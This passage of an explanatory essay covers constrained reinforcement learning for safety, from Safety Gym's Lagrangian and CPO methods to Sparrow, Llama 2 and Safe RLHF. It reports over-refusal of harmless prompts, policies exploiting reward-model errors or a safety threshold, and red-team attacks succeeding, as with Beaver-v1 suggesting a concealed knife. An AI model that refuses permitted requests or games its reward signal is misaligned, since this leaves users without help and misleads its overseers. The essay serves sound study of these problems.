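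1. **Collect episodes.** The robot acts with its current policy. Ray and colleagues used 30,000 steps per round for Point and Car, which is 30 episodes.
2. **Estimate reward and cost.** The trainer averages the total cost per episode. Two value functions predict how much reward and how much cost will follow from each state. Comparing these predictions with what happened gives each action a reward advantage A_r and a cost advantage A_c, which measure how much more reward and cost it brought than expected.
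3. **Update the policy.** PPO makes an action more likely if (A_r − λA_c) / (1 + λ) is positive and less likely if it is negative, with the usual clipping.
4. **Update the multiplier.** The trainer raises λ if the average cost was over budget and lowers it if the cost was under, with step size η.

Suppose the 30 episodes average 60 unsafe steps against a budget of 25, and η is 0.01. The multiplier rises by 0.01 × (60 − 25) = 0.35, so each unsafe step in the next round lowers the robot's reward by an additional 0.35 points.

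Dividing by 1 + λ keeps a large multiplier from causing destructively large updates. At λ = 3, reward counts for a quarter of the update and cost for three quarters. Stooke and colleagues keep two value functions because λ can change quickly, which would leave a single function trained on the combined score out of date. They also perform step 4 before step 3 so that the policy responds to the latest λ.

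### Constrained Policy Optimization

"Constrained Policy Optimization" (2017) introduced an algorithm of the same name (CPO). CPO calculates a new multiplier at each update, whereas PPO-Lagrangian carries its multiplier over from one round to the next. CPO approximates how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost, then looks for the nearby policy with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost is within budget. This calculation also produces the multiplier. If the proposed policy fails a check against the batch, CPO takes a shorter step. If no nearby policy meets the budget, it ignores reward for that update and only lowers the cost.

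The attraction is a guarantee that covers every update and not just the end of training. If the current policy is within budget, the next one satisfies

cost ≤ budget + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

where δ limits how far the policy may move in one update, and ε is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, from using the new policy for one move. The extra term can be enormous. With γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.01, it is about 1,400 times ε. The practical algorithm also relies on approximations that the theorem does not cover.

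In the 2017 experiments, CPO kept costs close to the limit, while a method with a learned multiplier often overshot or overcorrected. In one task, the multiplier method looked safe until around iteration 350, when the robot learned to run. Running suddenly increased the reward for violating the constraint, and the multiplier could not rise fast enough. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in the simplest tasks but could greatly reduce reward.

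### What the benchmark found

Ray and colleagues compared CPO with Lagrangian versions of PPO and of trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which CPO extends. They trained each method three times in each of the 18 environments. The figures below are averages at the end of training, relative to unconstrained PPO.

| Method | Return | Cost above budget | Cost rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
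| PPO, no constraint | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The two Lagrangian methods removed more than 97% of the excess cost. CPO removed only about 40% of it but kept 78% of the return, compared with 24% and 33% for the Lagrangian methods. Calling the Lagrangian methods better therefore depends on treating the budget as a real limit. Ray and colleagues treat it as one by ranking every agent that breaks the constraint below every agent that meets it.

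The result reversed the 2017 finding, and Achiam was the first author of the CPO paper, so he had little reason to favour this outcome. But Ray and colleagues tuned the methods by hand and warn that none may have reached its best performance. They also left out a part of the original CPO, a learned predictor of imminent violations that made the constraint stricter. This omission probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since CPO came close to its limit without the predictor in the 2017 tests. Ray and colleagues attribute the gap to approximation errors, which matter more in harder environments.

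The Lagrangian agents sometimes met the budget without doing the task. PPO-Lagrangian's average return over the Doggo environments was 0.0 and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 0.054, although unconstrained PPO learned to walk and scored well. A chatbot that refuses every request can likewise satisfy a safety constraint without being useful.

### Why the multiplier swings

Stooke and colleagues saw costs oscillate or overshoot in most Safety Gym environments when they used the ordinary multiplier. The example of policies A, B and C shows how this happens. A has a reward of 10 and a cost of 8, C has a reward of 4 and a cost of 0, and the budget is 4. When the multiplier is below 0.75, the agent chooses A and exceeds the budget, so the multiplier rises. When it is above 0.75, the agent chooses C, which gives up 6 points of reward and uses none of the budget, so the multiplier falls.

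The best solution is to follow A half the time, but delays make it hard to settle there. Suppose the agent follows A with probability p and C otherwise, and in each round shifts p slightly in the direction that raises the Lagrangian. The slope of the Lagrangian with respect to p is 6 − 8λ, so p and λ both stop moving only when λ is 0.75 and the cost is 4 at the same time.

Let p start at 0.9 and the multiplier λ at 0.75. This is already the correct value for λ, but λ rises because the cost is 7.2, above the limit of 4. By the time the cost has fallen to 4, λ is far above 0.75, so the cost keeps falling. The table shows 16 rounds, with step sizes of 0.05 for both p and λ. Its last column adds a correction described below.

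| Round | Multiplier, ordinary rule | Cost, ordinary rule | Cost with a proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 1.16 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 0.34 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| 16 | 0.82 | 7.1 | 4.1 |

Under the ordinary rule, the cost almost returns to its starting value after 16 rounds, and the cycle begins again. The average cost over a full cycle is close to the budget, but stopping training at round 8 produces an overly cautious agent, and stopping at round 16 produces one that breaks the norm most of the time.

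The swings are most serious when a robot learns in the real world, because someone could get hurt at each peak. A chatbot's harmful replies during training normally don't reach users, so the main danger is releasing a version of the model saved at the wrong point in the cycle.

### Proportional and derivative terms

Engineers who design thermostats and autopilots know this pattern. The ordinary multiplier is a running sum of past excesses, which they call integral control, and a sum takes time to build up and time to run down. The usual remedy is to add a proportional and a derivative term, which makes a PID controller. Stooke and colleagues apply it to the multiplier:

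λ = max(0, K_P × excess + K_I × sum of excesses + K_D × rise in cost)

The excess is the current cost minus the budget, so it is negative when the agent is under budget. The sum cannot fall below zero. The rise is the increase in cost since the last round, or zero if the cost fell. The designer chooses the constants K_P, K_I and K_D. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary Lagrangian method.

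The proportional term depends only on the current round. It raises the multiplier as soon as the agent exceeds the budget and disappears when the cost returns to the budget, so it has no lingering effect that could cause an overshoot. In the table's last column, where K_P is 0.1, the cost dips below the budget once and is within 0.3 of it by round 12. The sum is still needed to hold the multiplier at 0.75 when the cost equals the budget, because the proportional term is then zero.

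The derivative term can act before a violation. If the cost rises from 2 to 3 with a budget of 4, the other two terms lower the multiplier because the cost is still under budget, but the derivative term raises it. The derivative term ignores falling costs, so it doesn't slow down an agent that is returning to its budget.

Stooke and colleagues found that a proportional term removed the swings in their Doggo button task at four budgets while the reward stayed high. Raising the multiplier's step size also reduced the swings, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the agent earned less reward. Across four environments, the proportional term reduced the total excess cost during training over a wide range of step sizes, so the designer did not have to tune the step size exactly.

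*Saute RL* (2022), however, reports no significant difference between PID control and the ordinary TRPO-Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. When the Car robot had to reach a goal, PID control lowered the average cost from 16.7 to 13.7, but the cost that 1% of episodes exceeded rose from 64 to 83. *Saute RL* used a K_P of 0.1 on that task, while Stooke and colleagues used 0.25 and 1 in their main tests, which might explain some of the disagreement. PID control is best regarded as a small addition that helps in some settings.

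Both methods still depend partly on the scale of the rewards. If eating a ghost in Pac-Man earned twice as many points, a limit of one ghost per game would mean the same thing, but the multiplier would have to grow twice as large to enforce it. Stooke and colleagues therefore also rescale the cost's part of each update to match the size of the reward's part. With this change, training in one environment was almost identical whether they multiplied all rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

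### The route to language models

Achiam worked on CPO, Safety Gym and PID control. In *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) recounts that Safety Gym revealed the limits of CPO and prompted the turn to better Lagrange multiplier methods.

Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023) at Peking University published *OmniSafe*, a software library with dozens of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and a PID version of PPO. They cite the source papers for all three and tested their code in Safety Gym. Five months later, Dai and colleagues applied a learned cost and an adaptive multiplier to a language model. Six of that paper's eight authors had worked on OmniSafe, if Josef Dai and Juntao Dai, who give the same e-mail address, are the same person.

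The citations do not show this connection. Dai and colleagues cite Altman's textbook on constrained Markov decision processes and a 2017 paper on risk constraints by Chow and colleagues for their constrained problem, and Bertsekas for the Lagrangian method. The October 2023 version of their paper does not cite Safety Gym, CPO, the PID paper or OmniSafe. Its policy update divides by 1 + λ, as Stooke and colleagues had done, though its multiplier has no proportional or derivative term. Two teams could arrive at such a simple step separately, but this team had already implemented the earlier method.

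The overlap in authors between Safety Gym and OpenAI's language model papers shows that people at OpenAI knew about constrained training, but it is not evidence that the language model projects borrowed from it. Ray co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, and Amodei co-wrote a 2017 paper on learning rewards from human preferences, yet InstructGPT had one reward model and no separate cost. Achiam later co-wrote OpenAI's paper on rule-based rewards, which puts rules into the reward instead of setting a separate limit on violations.

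The evidence for a link to machine ethics is weaker still. The Safety Gym paper, the OmniSafe paper and the October 2023 version of the Safe RLHF paper do not cite Wu and Lin or Noothigattu and colleagues. Researchers can read work without citing it, but shared earlier sources are enough to explain the similarities. Wu and Lin built on the 1999 reward shaping paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, which Dai and colleagues also cite for the fixed penalty they compare with their multiplier.

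## Sparrow and Llama 2: a second reward model for rules and safety

Chatbot developers found the conflict between task and norm in their own preference data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained a chatbot to be both helpful and harmless using a single reward model, and measures how much the two aims conflicted. DeepMind's Sparrow (2022) and Meta's Llama 2 (2023) each used a separate reward model for the norm. These systems are now outdated, but they mark the shift from counting violations exactly, as in Pac-Man and Safety Gym, to judging them with a learned model.

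### One reward model for two aims

Bai and colleagues collected two sets of comparisons. For the helpfulness set, crowdworkers asked a language model for help with a task and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. For the harmlessness set, they tried to provoke harmful replies (red teaming) and chose the more harmful one. The first batch had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons. The workers mostly used their own idea of what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

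To measure the conflict, Bai and colleagues trained reward models on mixtures of the two sets, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%, with 42,000 comparisons each time. A reward model trained on only one set scored far below 50%, the level of random guessing, when tested on the other, so it had learned something systematically wrong for the new data. If someone asks how to rob a bank, for example, a model trained only on helpfulness will tend to give the detailed plan the higher score.

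Reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons learned to judge both, and larger models did so more easily. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness comparisons ten times their normal training weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. They suggest that larger models are better at separating harmful requests from reasonable ones, and so can apply a different standard to each. If that is right, the case for a second reward model gets weaker as models grow.

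The conflict reappeared when Bai and colleagues trained the chatbot itself. Many of the policies from an earlier stage of the project gave the same exaggerated reply to every remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to any user who expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues think these policies were optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. "I can't answer that" probably gets a very good score on a red-teaming prompt, and it is much easier to learn than a helpful answer.

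The way they collected the data made this worse. Workers picked the more harmful reply, so the comparisons showed the model what to avoid but rarely what a good reply to a harmful request looks like. Bai and colleagues wanted the model to act as a "hostage negotiator" who explains why a request is harmful and tries to talk the user out of it. They partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning.

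Bai and colleagues' chatbot trained on both sets was much less harmful than one trained on helpfulness alone. But when workers judged only helpfulness, they preferred the helpfulness-only chatbot. Bai and colleagues attribute part of this gap to their data collection and expect that some of it is real. Anthropic's follow-up, *Constitutional AI* (2022), starts with a purely helpful model and then trains it to be harmless.

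Bai and colleagues write that harmlessness often "acts as a constraint on helpfulness", but their training imposes no constraint. People judge harmlessness separately from helpfulness, as the norm was kept separate in the Pac-Man agent's demonstrations, and training then combines the two in a single score.

### Sparrow: one rule at a time

Sparrow was a research chatbot that could search the internet for evidence. Its designers kept the norm separate for longer by breaking good conduct down into 23 plain-language rules, such as not making threatening statements and not claiming to be a person, and asking raters about each rule individually. A participant would try to trick Sparrow into breaking a particular rule and then judge whether it had done so. This question is narrower than asking which of two replies is less harmful, and the answer shows which rule Sparrow broke.

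A rule-conditioned reward model was trained on these judgments. It takes the conversation and the text of a rule as input and estimates whether Sparrow broke that rule. Because the rule is part of the input, one network can cover the whole list, and what it learns about insults may help it recognize threats. A second reward model was trained on raters' choices between replies to predict which ones people prefer.

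During reinforcement learning, Sparrow's reward added the rule score to the preference score. The rule score acts as a fixed penalty, so a high enough preference score can offset a probable violation. The Pac-Man agent with its weight w had the same weakness, although Sparrow's norm signal is much richer.

Participants who tried to trick the trained Sparrow into breaking a rule succeeded 8% of the time. According to DeepMind (2022), the original dialogue model broke the rules roughly three times as often under similar attempts. People also preferred Sparrow's replies to those of the baseline models, so it had not become safer just by refusing everything.

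Sparrow's 8% isn't directly comparable with the Pac-Man norm policy's three ghosts eaten in 100 games, because nobody was trying to make the Pac-Man policy fail. A determined user can also try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 57% chance of making Sparrow break a rule at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since people learn from their failures and some rules are easier to break than others, but an average of 8% is still too high for a rule that matters. VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot* reports that DeepMind regarded Sparrow as a proof of concept that was not ready for release.

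The 8% also differs from a count of ghosts because it depends on people's judgments about whether a reply was a threat or harmful advice. During training, the rule model's predictions replaced those judgments. OpenAI later used a language model to judge whether replies followed rules.

### Llama 2: separate scores for safety and helpfulness

Meta released Llama 2 and a chat version, Llama 2-Chat, in July 2023. *Llama 2* (2023) gives two reasons for separating safety from helpfulness. First, annotators can follow specific guidelines for each, since instructions for making a bomb could count as helpful but still be unsafe. Second, the task is harder for a single reward model, which must both identify the better reply and distinguish adversarial prompts from innocent ones.

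Annotators wrote a prompt, compared two replies and marked how strongly they preferred one. In the safety comparisons, they also labelled each reply as safe or unsafe. In 18% of these comparisons only the preferred reply was safe, in 47% both were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe. Meta left out cases where the annotator had preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one, because it believed people would prefer safer replies anyway. This exclusion removes the most direct evidence of the conflict that Bai and colleagues had measured.

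The table shows how often each reward model agreed with the annotators on Meta's own test comparisons. The "clear" columns cover pairs where the annotator called one reply significantly better.

| Reward model | Safety, all pairs | Safety, clear pairs | Helpfulness, all pairs | Helpfulness, clear pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 64.5% | 94.3% | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Helpfulness | 62.8% | 89.9% | 63.2% | 80.7% |

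Each model does best on its own subject, but the safety model judges helpfulness poorly, while the helpfulness model judges safety almost as well as the safety model does. The training data probably explains this difference. Meta mixed safety comparisons into the helpfulness model's data, but only 10% of the safety model's data was about helpfulness. Neither model was trained equally for both jobs, so the table doesn't directly measure what Meta gained by using two models instead of one.

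The figures also show how much less precise a learned reward model is than a direct count. The safety reward model disagrees with the annotators on about a third of all safety pairs, mostly those that the annotators themselves found hard to tell apart.

### When the safety score takes over

Each reward model gives a reply a score between 0 and 1. Call the safety score S and the helpfulness score H. In the stage of training that used proximal policy optimization, Meta combined them as follows:

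- score = S if the prompt has a safety tag or S < 0.15
- score = H otherwise

The tag marks prompts that might draw out an unsafe reply. For those prompts, and for any reply with a safety score below 0.15, Meta used only the safety score. Otherwise it used only the helpfulness score. Meta then applied the logit function, log(score / (1 − score)), rescaled the results and subtracted the usual KL penalty. Neither the logit nor the rescaling changes which of two replies to a prompt has the higher score.

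The tag selects the safety score much as the Pac-Man bandit selected the norm policy while a ghost was scared. But the bandit switched between two policies during play, while Meta used the two scores to train a single policy. The finished Llama 2-Chat therefore had no component that could show whether safety or helpfulness had shaped a given reply.

Meta chose 0.15 by checking it against the labelled safety data. Of the replies scoring below the threshold, 89% were unsafe (the precision). But only 55% of the unsafe replies scored below it (the recall), so the threshold missed 45%. These misses matter less on tagged prompts, where the safety score applies whatever its value. On an untagged prompt, a missed unsafe reply receives its full helpfulness score. The recall figure comes from prompts written to provoke violations, so recall on everyday prompts could be higher or lower.

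### One prompt and two replies

Suppose a user asks how to get rid of a wasp nest, and the prompt has no safety tag. One reply gives detailed instructions for burning the nest with petrol. The other suggests using a shop-bought spray at dusk. The scores below are invented. In the middle row, the safety model rates the petrol reply slightly higher. The last two columns show a weighted sum, H + w × S.

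| Reply | H | S | Llama 2's rule | w = 0.25 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.925 | 1.00 |
| Petrol, rated slightly safer | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| Spray | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.40 |

Under Llama 2's rule, the spray reply scores higher as long as the petrol reply's safety score is below the threshold. When that safety score rises from 0.10 to 0.16, the petrol reply's combined score jumps from 0.10 to 0.90, which is higher than the spray reply's. The same change barely affects the weighted sum, which is higher for the petrol reply only if the weight w is below about 0.43.

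The advantage of the threshold is that helpfulness can't make up for a low safety score. The petrol reply earns at most 0.15 as long as the safety model considers it dangerous, however helpful it is. Under a weighted sum, a more helpful petrol reply earns a higher reward, and the designer has to find one weight that works for all prompts. The drawback is that the threshold relies on the safety model being accurate near 0.15. A policy that learns to write dangerous replies scoring 0.16 gets the full reward for them.

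A budget instead limits the average cost of replies. Let the cost of a reply be 1 − S, so that petrol has a cost of 0.9 and the spray 0.2, and let the limit be 0.3. The best policy then gives the petrol reply about 14% of the time. If the safety model rates petrol at 0.16, the share rises only to about 16%, so a budget is far less sensitive than the threshold to a small error in the safety score. But a budget deliberately allows some dangerous replies, whereas the threshold is meant to discourage all of them. And since a budget usually covers the average over all prompts, very safe answers about cooking could offset more petrol replies.

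Llama 2's rule doesn't give safety strict priority, because it can compare one reply's helpfulness with another's safety. Suppose the policy could also refuse to discuss wasps at all, with a helpfulness score of 0.05 and a safety score of 0.95. The refusal passes the safety threshold, so its reward is its helpfulness score, 0.05, while the petrol reply's reward is its safety score, 0.10. The rule therefore ranks a useless safe reply below a dangerous one, which could never happen under the definition of a constraint that Roijers and colleagues use.

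Tagging a prompt creates the opposite problem, because the reward then ignores helpfulness. If the wasp prompt were tagged, the refusal at 0.95 would beat the sensible advice about spray at 0.80. How often this happened depended on how the safety model scored refusals and on which prompts Meta tagged.

### Helpfulness, refusals and the judge's blind spots

To test whether safety training makes a model less helpful, Meta kept the helpfulness data fixed at about 900,000 examples and varied the safety data from none to about 100,000 examples. With more safety data, the average safety score rose markedly and the average helpfulness score stayed flat. Meta suggests that it had enough helpfulness data to prevent a loss. But the scores came from Meta's own two reward models, so the test can't reveal problems that those models don't detect.

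A separate check on refusals, however, found that more safety data made the model refuse more legitimate requests. *Llama 2* acknowledges that in some instances "our safety tuning goes too far". Over-refusal was rare on ordinary helpfulness prompts, at about 0.05% even with all the safety data. It was much more common on a set of 210 harmless prompts written to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack. Words like "bomb" could be enough to trigger a refusal.

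The average helpfulness score did not reveal this because the affected prompts are a tiny part of ordinary use. A Safety Gym robot that met its budget by standing still was easy to spot because its return was close to zero. Llama 2-Chat did well on almost all prompts but failed on a small set of them, so Meta had to build a special test to detect the failures.

As an independent check, Meta had three people judge each reply to roughly 2,000 adversarial prompts and counted a violation when at least two of them saw one. Llama 2-Chat's violation rate was comparable to or lower than those of the other chatbots tested. Falcon, an open model, had a violation rate similar to that of the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, but partly because its replies were only a sentence or two long. Falcon's average rating, on a scale that also accounted for helpfulness, was much lower. All the models tended to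 do worse in longer conversations.

The raters agreed more about safety than about helpfulness. On a statistic where 1 means perfect agreement, their safety ratings scored between 0.70 and 0.95, and their helpfulness comparisons between 0.37 and 0.55. The two tasks used different scales and prompts, so this isn't a clean test of whether norms are easier to judge separately. Dai and colleagues took up that question later that year.

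Meta also had more than 350 people attack the models over several months and used what they found in further training. For the smallest Llama 2-Chat, the number of successful attack prompts per person per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45. Like Sparrow's 8%, this is a large improvement, but a patient attacker still has a good chance of succeeding.

Unlike a counter, a learned reward model also has to be updated. As the policy changes, its replies become unlike those the reward model was trained on, and the reward model's accuracy can drop quickly. Meta therefore collected new comparisons every week, using its latest models. Bai and colleagues show the risk of not updating the reward model. They trained two reward models on separate halves of their data, trained a policy to score well on one, and used the other as a check. The two agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first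 kept giving higher scores than the second, because the policy was partly learning to exploit the first model's mistakes.

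## Safe RLHF: a separate cost model and an adaptive multiplier

Sparrow and Llama 2 each had a separate score for the norm, but neither had a budget for violations. In October 2023, Dai and colleagues at Peking University introduced Safe RLHF, which trains a language model on a constrained problem like those in Safety Gym, with the harm in a reply as the cost. They described it as the first method to combine safe reinforcement learning with RLHF.

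Safe RLHF started from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 52,000 examples to follow instructions. Alpaca could give both harmful and harmless answers to the same question, so annotators could compare them. Three rounds of data collection and training produced the models Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3.

### Two rankings and a safety label

Seventy crowdworkers annotated the data in two stages. They first checked each question and its answer against 14 categories of harm, including violence, privacy violation, self-harm and financial crime. They labeled the pair "safe" only if it posed no risk in any category. Workers judged the question and answer together, so a dangerous question could still get a safe label if the answer removed the risk. Some categories are very broad. For example, "Controversial Topics, Politics" covers discussions of divisive topics or political ideologies,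 which many people would not call harmful.

The workers then ranked the answers to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which describes the resulting dataset, gives the example of a user who asks how to make methamphetamine. Detailed instructions rank high for helpfulness, because that ranking considers only quality, clarity and relevance, but very low for harmlessness. The one fixed rule in the harmlessness ranking was that answers labeled safe ranked above answers labeled unsafe.

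Each question had three to six answers, which gave about 31,000 pairs in the first round. By Dai and colleagues' counts, both answers were unsafe in 44% of these pairs and both were safe in 41%. By the third round, both were unsafe in only 6% of pairs and both were safe in 83%, so the harmlessness ranking was mostly between two safe answers.

### A cost model with a fixed zero

The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness data trained the cost model, which gives a higher score to a more harmful reply. To give the costs the fixed zero that a budget needs, Dai and colleagues added the safety labels to the loss. For each pair of replies it is

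loss = −log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁ × C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂ × C(y₂))

Here C(y) is the cost of reply y, and y₁ is the reply the workers ranked as more harmful. The sign s is +1 for a reply labeled harmful and −1 for one labeled harmless. The first term falls as C(y₁) rises relative to C(y₂). The other two fall as harmful replies get positive costs and harmless replies get negative ones.

Dai and colleagues show that the label terms fit within the Bradley–Terry model. They use a virtual reply y₀, which lies exactly on the border between harmful and harmless and has a cost of 0. Labelling y as harmful then amounts to ranking it as more harmful than y₀, which has probability σ(C(y) − 0) = σ(C(y)) under the Bradley–Terry formula. Labelling y as harmless amounts to the opposite ranking, with probability σ(−C(y)). Nobody has to write the virtual reply, because only its cost enters the formula.

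Suppose the cost model assigns a cost of 2 to a harmful reply and −1 to a harmless one. The comparison term is 0.05 and the label terms are 0.13 and 0.31, for a total loss of 0.49. If we add 5 to both costs, the comparison term stays at 0.05, but the harmless reply now has a cost of 4 and its label term rises to 4.02. The total loss is 4.07, so training would move the costs back down.

Dai and colleagues also trained a cost model without the label terms. It predicted 69.5% of the harmlessness rankings and 55.4% of the safety labels, and the costs of safe and unsafe answers overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. The overlap is probably because the workers only compared answers to the same question. A model trained on comparisons alone can add one number to the cost of every answer about cooking and another to the cost of every answer about explosives without changing its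 loss. With the label terms, the first-round cost model predicted 74.47% of the rankings and 95.62% of the labels, so the labels seem to have improved the rankings too.

### The training objective

Dai and colleagues write the constrained problem as

min over π, max over λ ≥ 0, of −reward(π) + λ × (cost(π) − budget)

This is the Lagrangian with its sign reversed. If a policy is over budget, the expression has no maximum, because λ can grow without limit. If a policy is within budget, the maximum is −reward(π), because the cost term disappears when λ = 0 or the budget is exactly met. The policy with the lowest maximum is therefore the most helpful one within the budget.

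Training follows the PPO-Lagrangian loop from Safety Gym, so the policy update weights reward by 1/(1 + λ) and cost by λ/(1 + λ). Dai and colleagues include the KL penalty in both the reward and the cost. Because the weights sum to 1, the penalty has the same strength for any λ.

The multiplier's update is less familiar:

ln λ ← ln λ + α × λ × (cost(π) − budget)

where α is a step size and a moving average of recent costs stands in for cost(π). Working with the logarithm keeps λ above zero. It also makes the multiplier quick to change when it is large and slow when it is small. With α at 0.01 and an average cost 2 above the budget, one update takes λ from 4 to 4.33, but from 0.1 only to 0.1002. If the multiplier has shrunk during a long safe stretch, it will take many updates to recover when harmful replies return.

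### From Alpaca-7B to Beaver-v3

The first round used prompts from existing collections, most of them about harmful subjects. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the latest model and added prompts similar to the successful attacks. Beaver-v1, for example, declined to name an ideal murder weapon but suggested a small, concealed knife in the same reply. It also wrote a Python program that judged government officials by race, although it refused to do so when asked directly.

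Crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's replies on the evaluation set as harmful, and 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Evaluators also compared the models' replies in pairs, and Dai and colleagues converted the results into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. By human judgment, Beaver-v3 scored 363.86 points higher than Alpaca for helpfulness and 237.98 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, people would find Beaver-v3 more helpful in about 89% of comparisons and more harmless in about 80%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 244.91 points for helpfulness and 268.31 for harmlessness.

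Alpaca had learned only from example answers, with no preference training, so it had room to improve in both helpfulness and harmlessness. Improving both at once is a good result, but the two aims could still conflict.

The evaluation was also fairly close to the training, since its prompts covered the same 14 categories and some were held-out attacks from the earlier rounds. The researchers had written those attacks against Beaver-v1 and Beaver-v2, so 2.45% is not the failure rate that people would find by probing Beaver-v3 itself. DeepMind got Sparrow's 8% from people who were trying to trick Sparrow itself.

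Meta tested for over-refusal with a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous. Dai and colleagues report no such test, though one of their examples suggests that they needed one. A red-teamer asked for the advantages of restricting access to education, which a student preparing for a debate could also reasonably ask. Beaver-v2 listed some, which Dai and colleagues count as a successful attack, while Beaver-v3 refused.

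### Are separate judgments more consistent?

One argument for separating helpfulness from harmlessness is that people find it easier to judge one thing at a time. To test this, Dai and colleagues had workers annotate the first-round replies again with a single overall preference. Workers agreed 61.65% of the time on the overall preference, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged these separately. The research team also checked a tenth of the data, and its agreement with the workers fell from at least 90% with separate labels to below 80% with a single label.

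The larger BeaverTails dataset weakens this argument. It has 361,903 pairs for each ranking, and Ji and colleagues report agreement of 62.39% for helpfulness and 60.91% for harmlessness. These figures are about the same as the 61.65% for the single label, although the comparison is not controlled. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so none of the rankings is very consistent. Part of the agreement on harmlessness follows from the rule that safe answers rank above unsafe ones.

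Dai and colleagues found in early discussions that workers could have trouble understanding the "artificially decoupled" criteria for the two judgments, and wrote two guides to explain them.

Agreement was much higher on the safety label, at 81.68% in the larger dataset. Since 55% of those labels were "unsafe", random labelling in the same proportions would give about 51% agreement. People seem to agree more readily on whether a reply is harmful than on which of two replies is worse. This is encouraging for the constraint, because the safety labels determine where its zero lies.

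### A classifier in place of the cost model

If the labels are more consistent than the rankings, a simpler design would drop the rankings and use a safety classifier's output as the cost. Dai and colleagues tried this and found it improved harmlessness much less than their cost model did. Ji and colleagues report a similar test with 14 classifiers, one for each category of harm. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model to Alpaca-7B.

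| Training method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 85.57% | 82.57% |
| Cost = highest of the 14 probabilities | 74.00% | 64.50% |
| Cost = average of the 14 probabilities | 69.43% | 59.07% |
| Single overall preference | 65.07% | 68.64% |

Averaging the probabilities is a poor measure of harm. A reply that certainly promotes terrorism but falls in no other category averages 0.07, while a reply with a 50% chance of belonging to each of three mild categories averages 0.11. Taking the highest probability fixes this problem, but the result is still well below that of Safe RLHF.

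The likely reason is that a classifier learns only whether a reply is safe. In the first round, both answers were unsafe in 44% of pairs, and only the rankings show which of the two is worse. With the rankings, the policy gets credit for replacing a very harmful reply with a slightly harmful one. Dai and colleagues say that the rankings provide a direction for training and the labels provide the threshold. Some of the gap may also arise because the classifiers' costs are on a different scale, so a budget that suits one cost may not suit the other.

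The last row of the table supports separating the two aims. The model trained on a single overall preference beat Alpaca on both measures but fell short of Safe RLHF by 20 points on helpfulness and 14 on harmlessness. Safe RLHF differs from this model in both labels and training method, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Seven fixed penalties

Dai and colleagues also kept the reward and cost models but replaced the multiplier with a fixed penalty. They trained on the reward R − ν × C, with the weight ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and used GPT-4 to compare the resulting models with Alpaca. Weights of 0.01 and 0.5 favoured helpfulness too strongly, and weights of 5 and above favoured harmlessness too strongly. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but the improvements were still smaller than those of Safe RLHF.

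It is odd in theory that Safe RLHF beats all seven fixed penalties. If the multiplier settles at 1.4, the best policy is also optimal under a fixed penalty of 1.4, though other policies may tie with it. Adjusting the multiplier can find a good weight, but it cannot improve the best available trade-off.

The advantage must therefore come from somewhere else. The best fixed weight might lie between 1 and 2, a range Dai and colleagues did not test. Training also stops before the policy reaches an optimum, so a changing weight can lead to a different model from a constant one. The KL penalty might matter too. Safe RLHF divides its objective by 1 + λ, while a fixed weight of 100 makes the cost term so large that an unchanged KL penalty would hardly restrain the policy. With so few trained models, some of the difference could also be due to chance.

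The adaptive multiplier has a practical advantage over fixed penalties, which may require a designer to train several models to find a good weight. Each round of Safe RLHF took 10 to 20 hours of training, according to Dai and colleagues. But they still had to choose some settings, and between rounds they changed the multiplier's starting value, its step size and the budget, which was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

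The budget is also harder to interpret than in Safety Gym, where a limit of 25 meant 25 unsafe steps per episode. A limit of −3 on a learned scale doesn't correspond to a number of harmful replies, so a designer has to train the model and count them to find out what the limit allows. OpenAI argued that constraints let designers choose an outcome instead of a weight, but in Safe RLHF they choose a number that is related to the outcome only through the cost model.

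### The Pac-Man jump, prompt by prompt

Noothigattu and colleagues' Pac-Man agent went from eating many ghosts to eating almost none after a tiny increase in the weight w. The seven language models show a similar pattern at the extremes, where one aim is met at the expense of the other.

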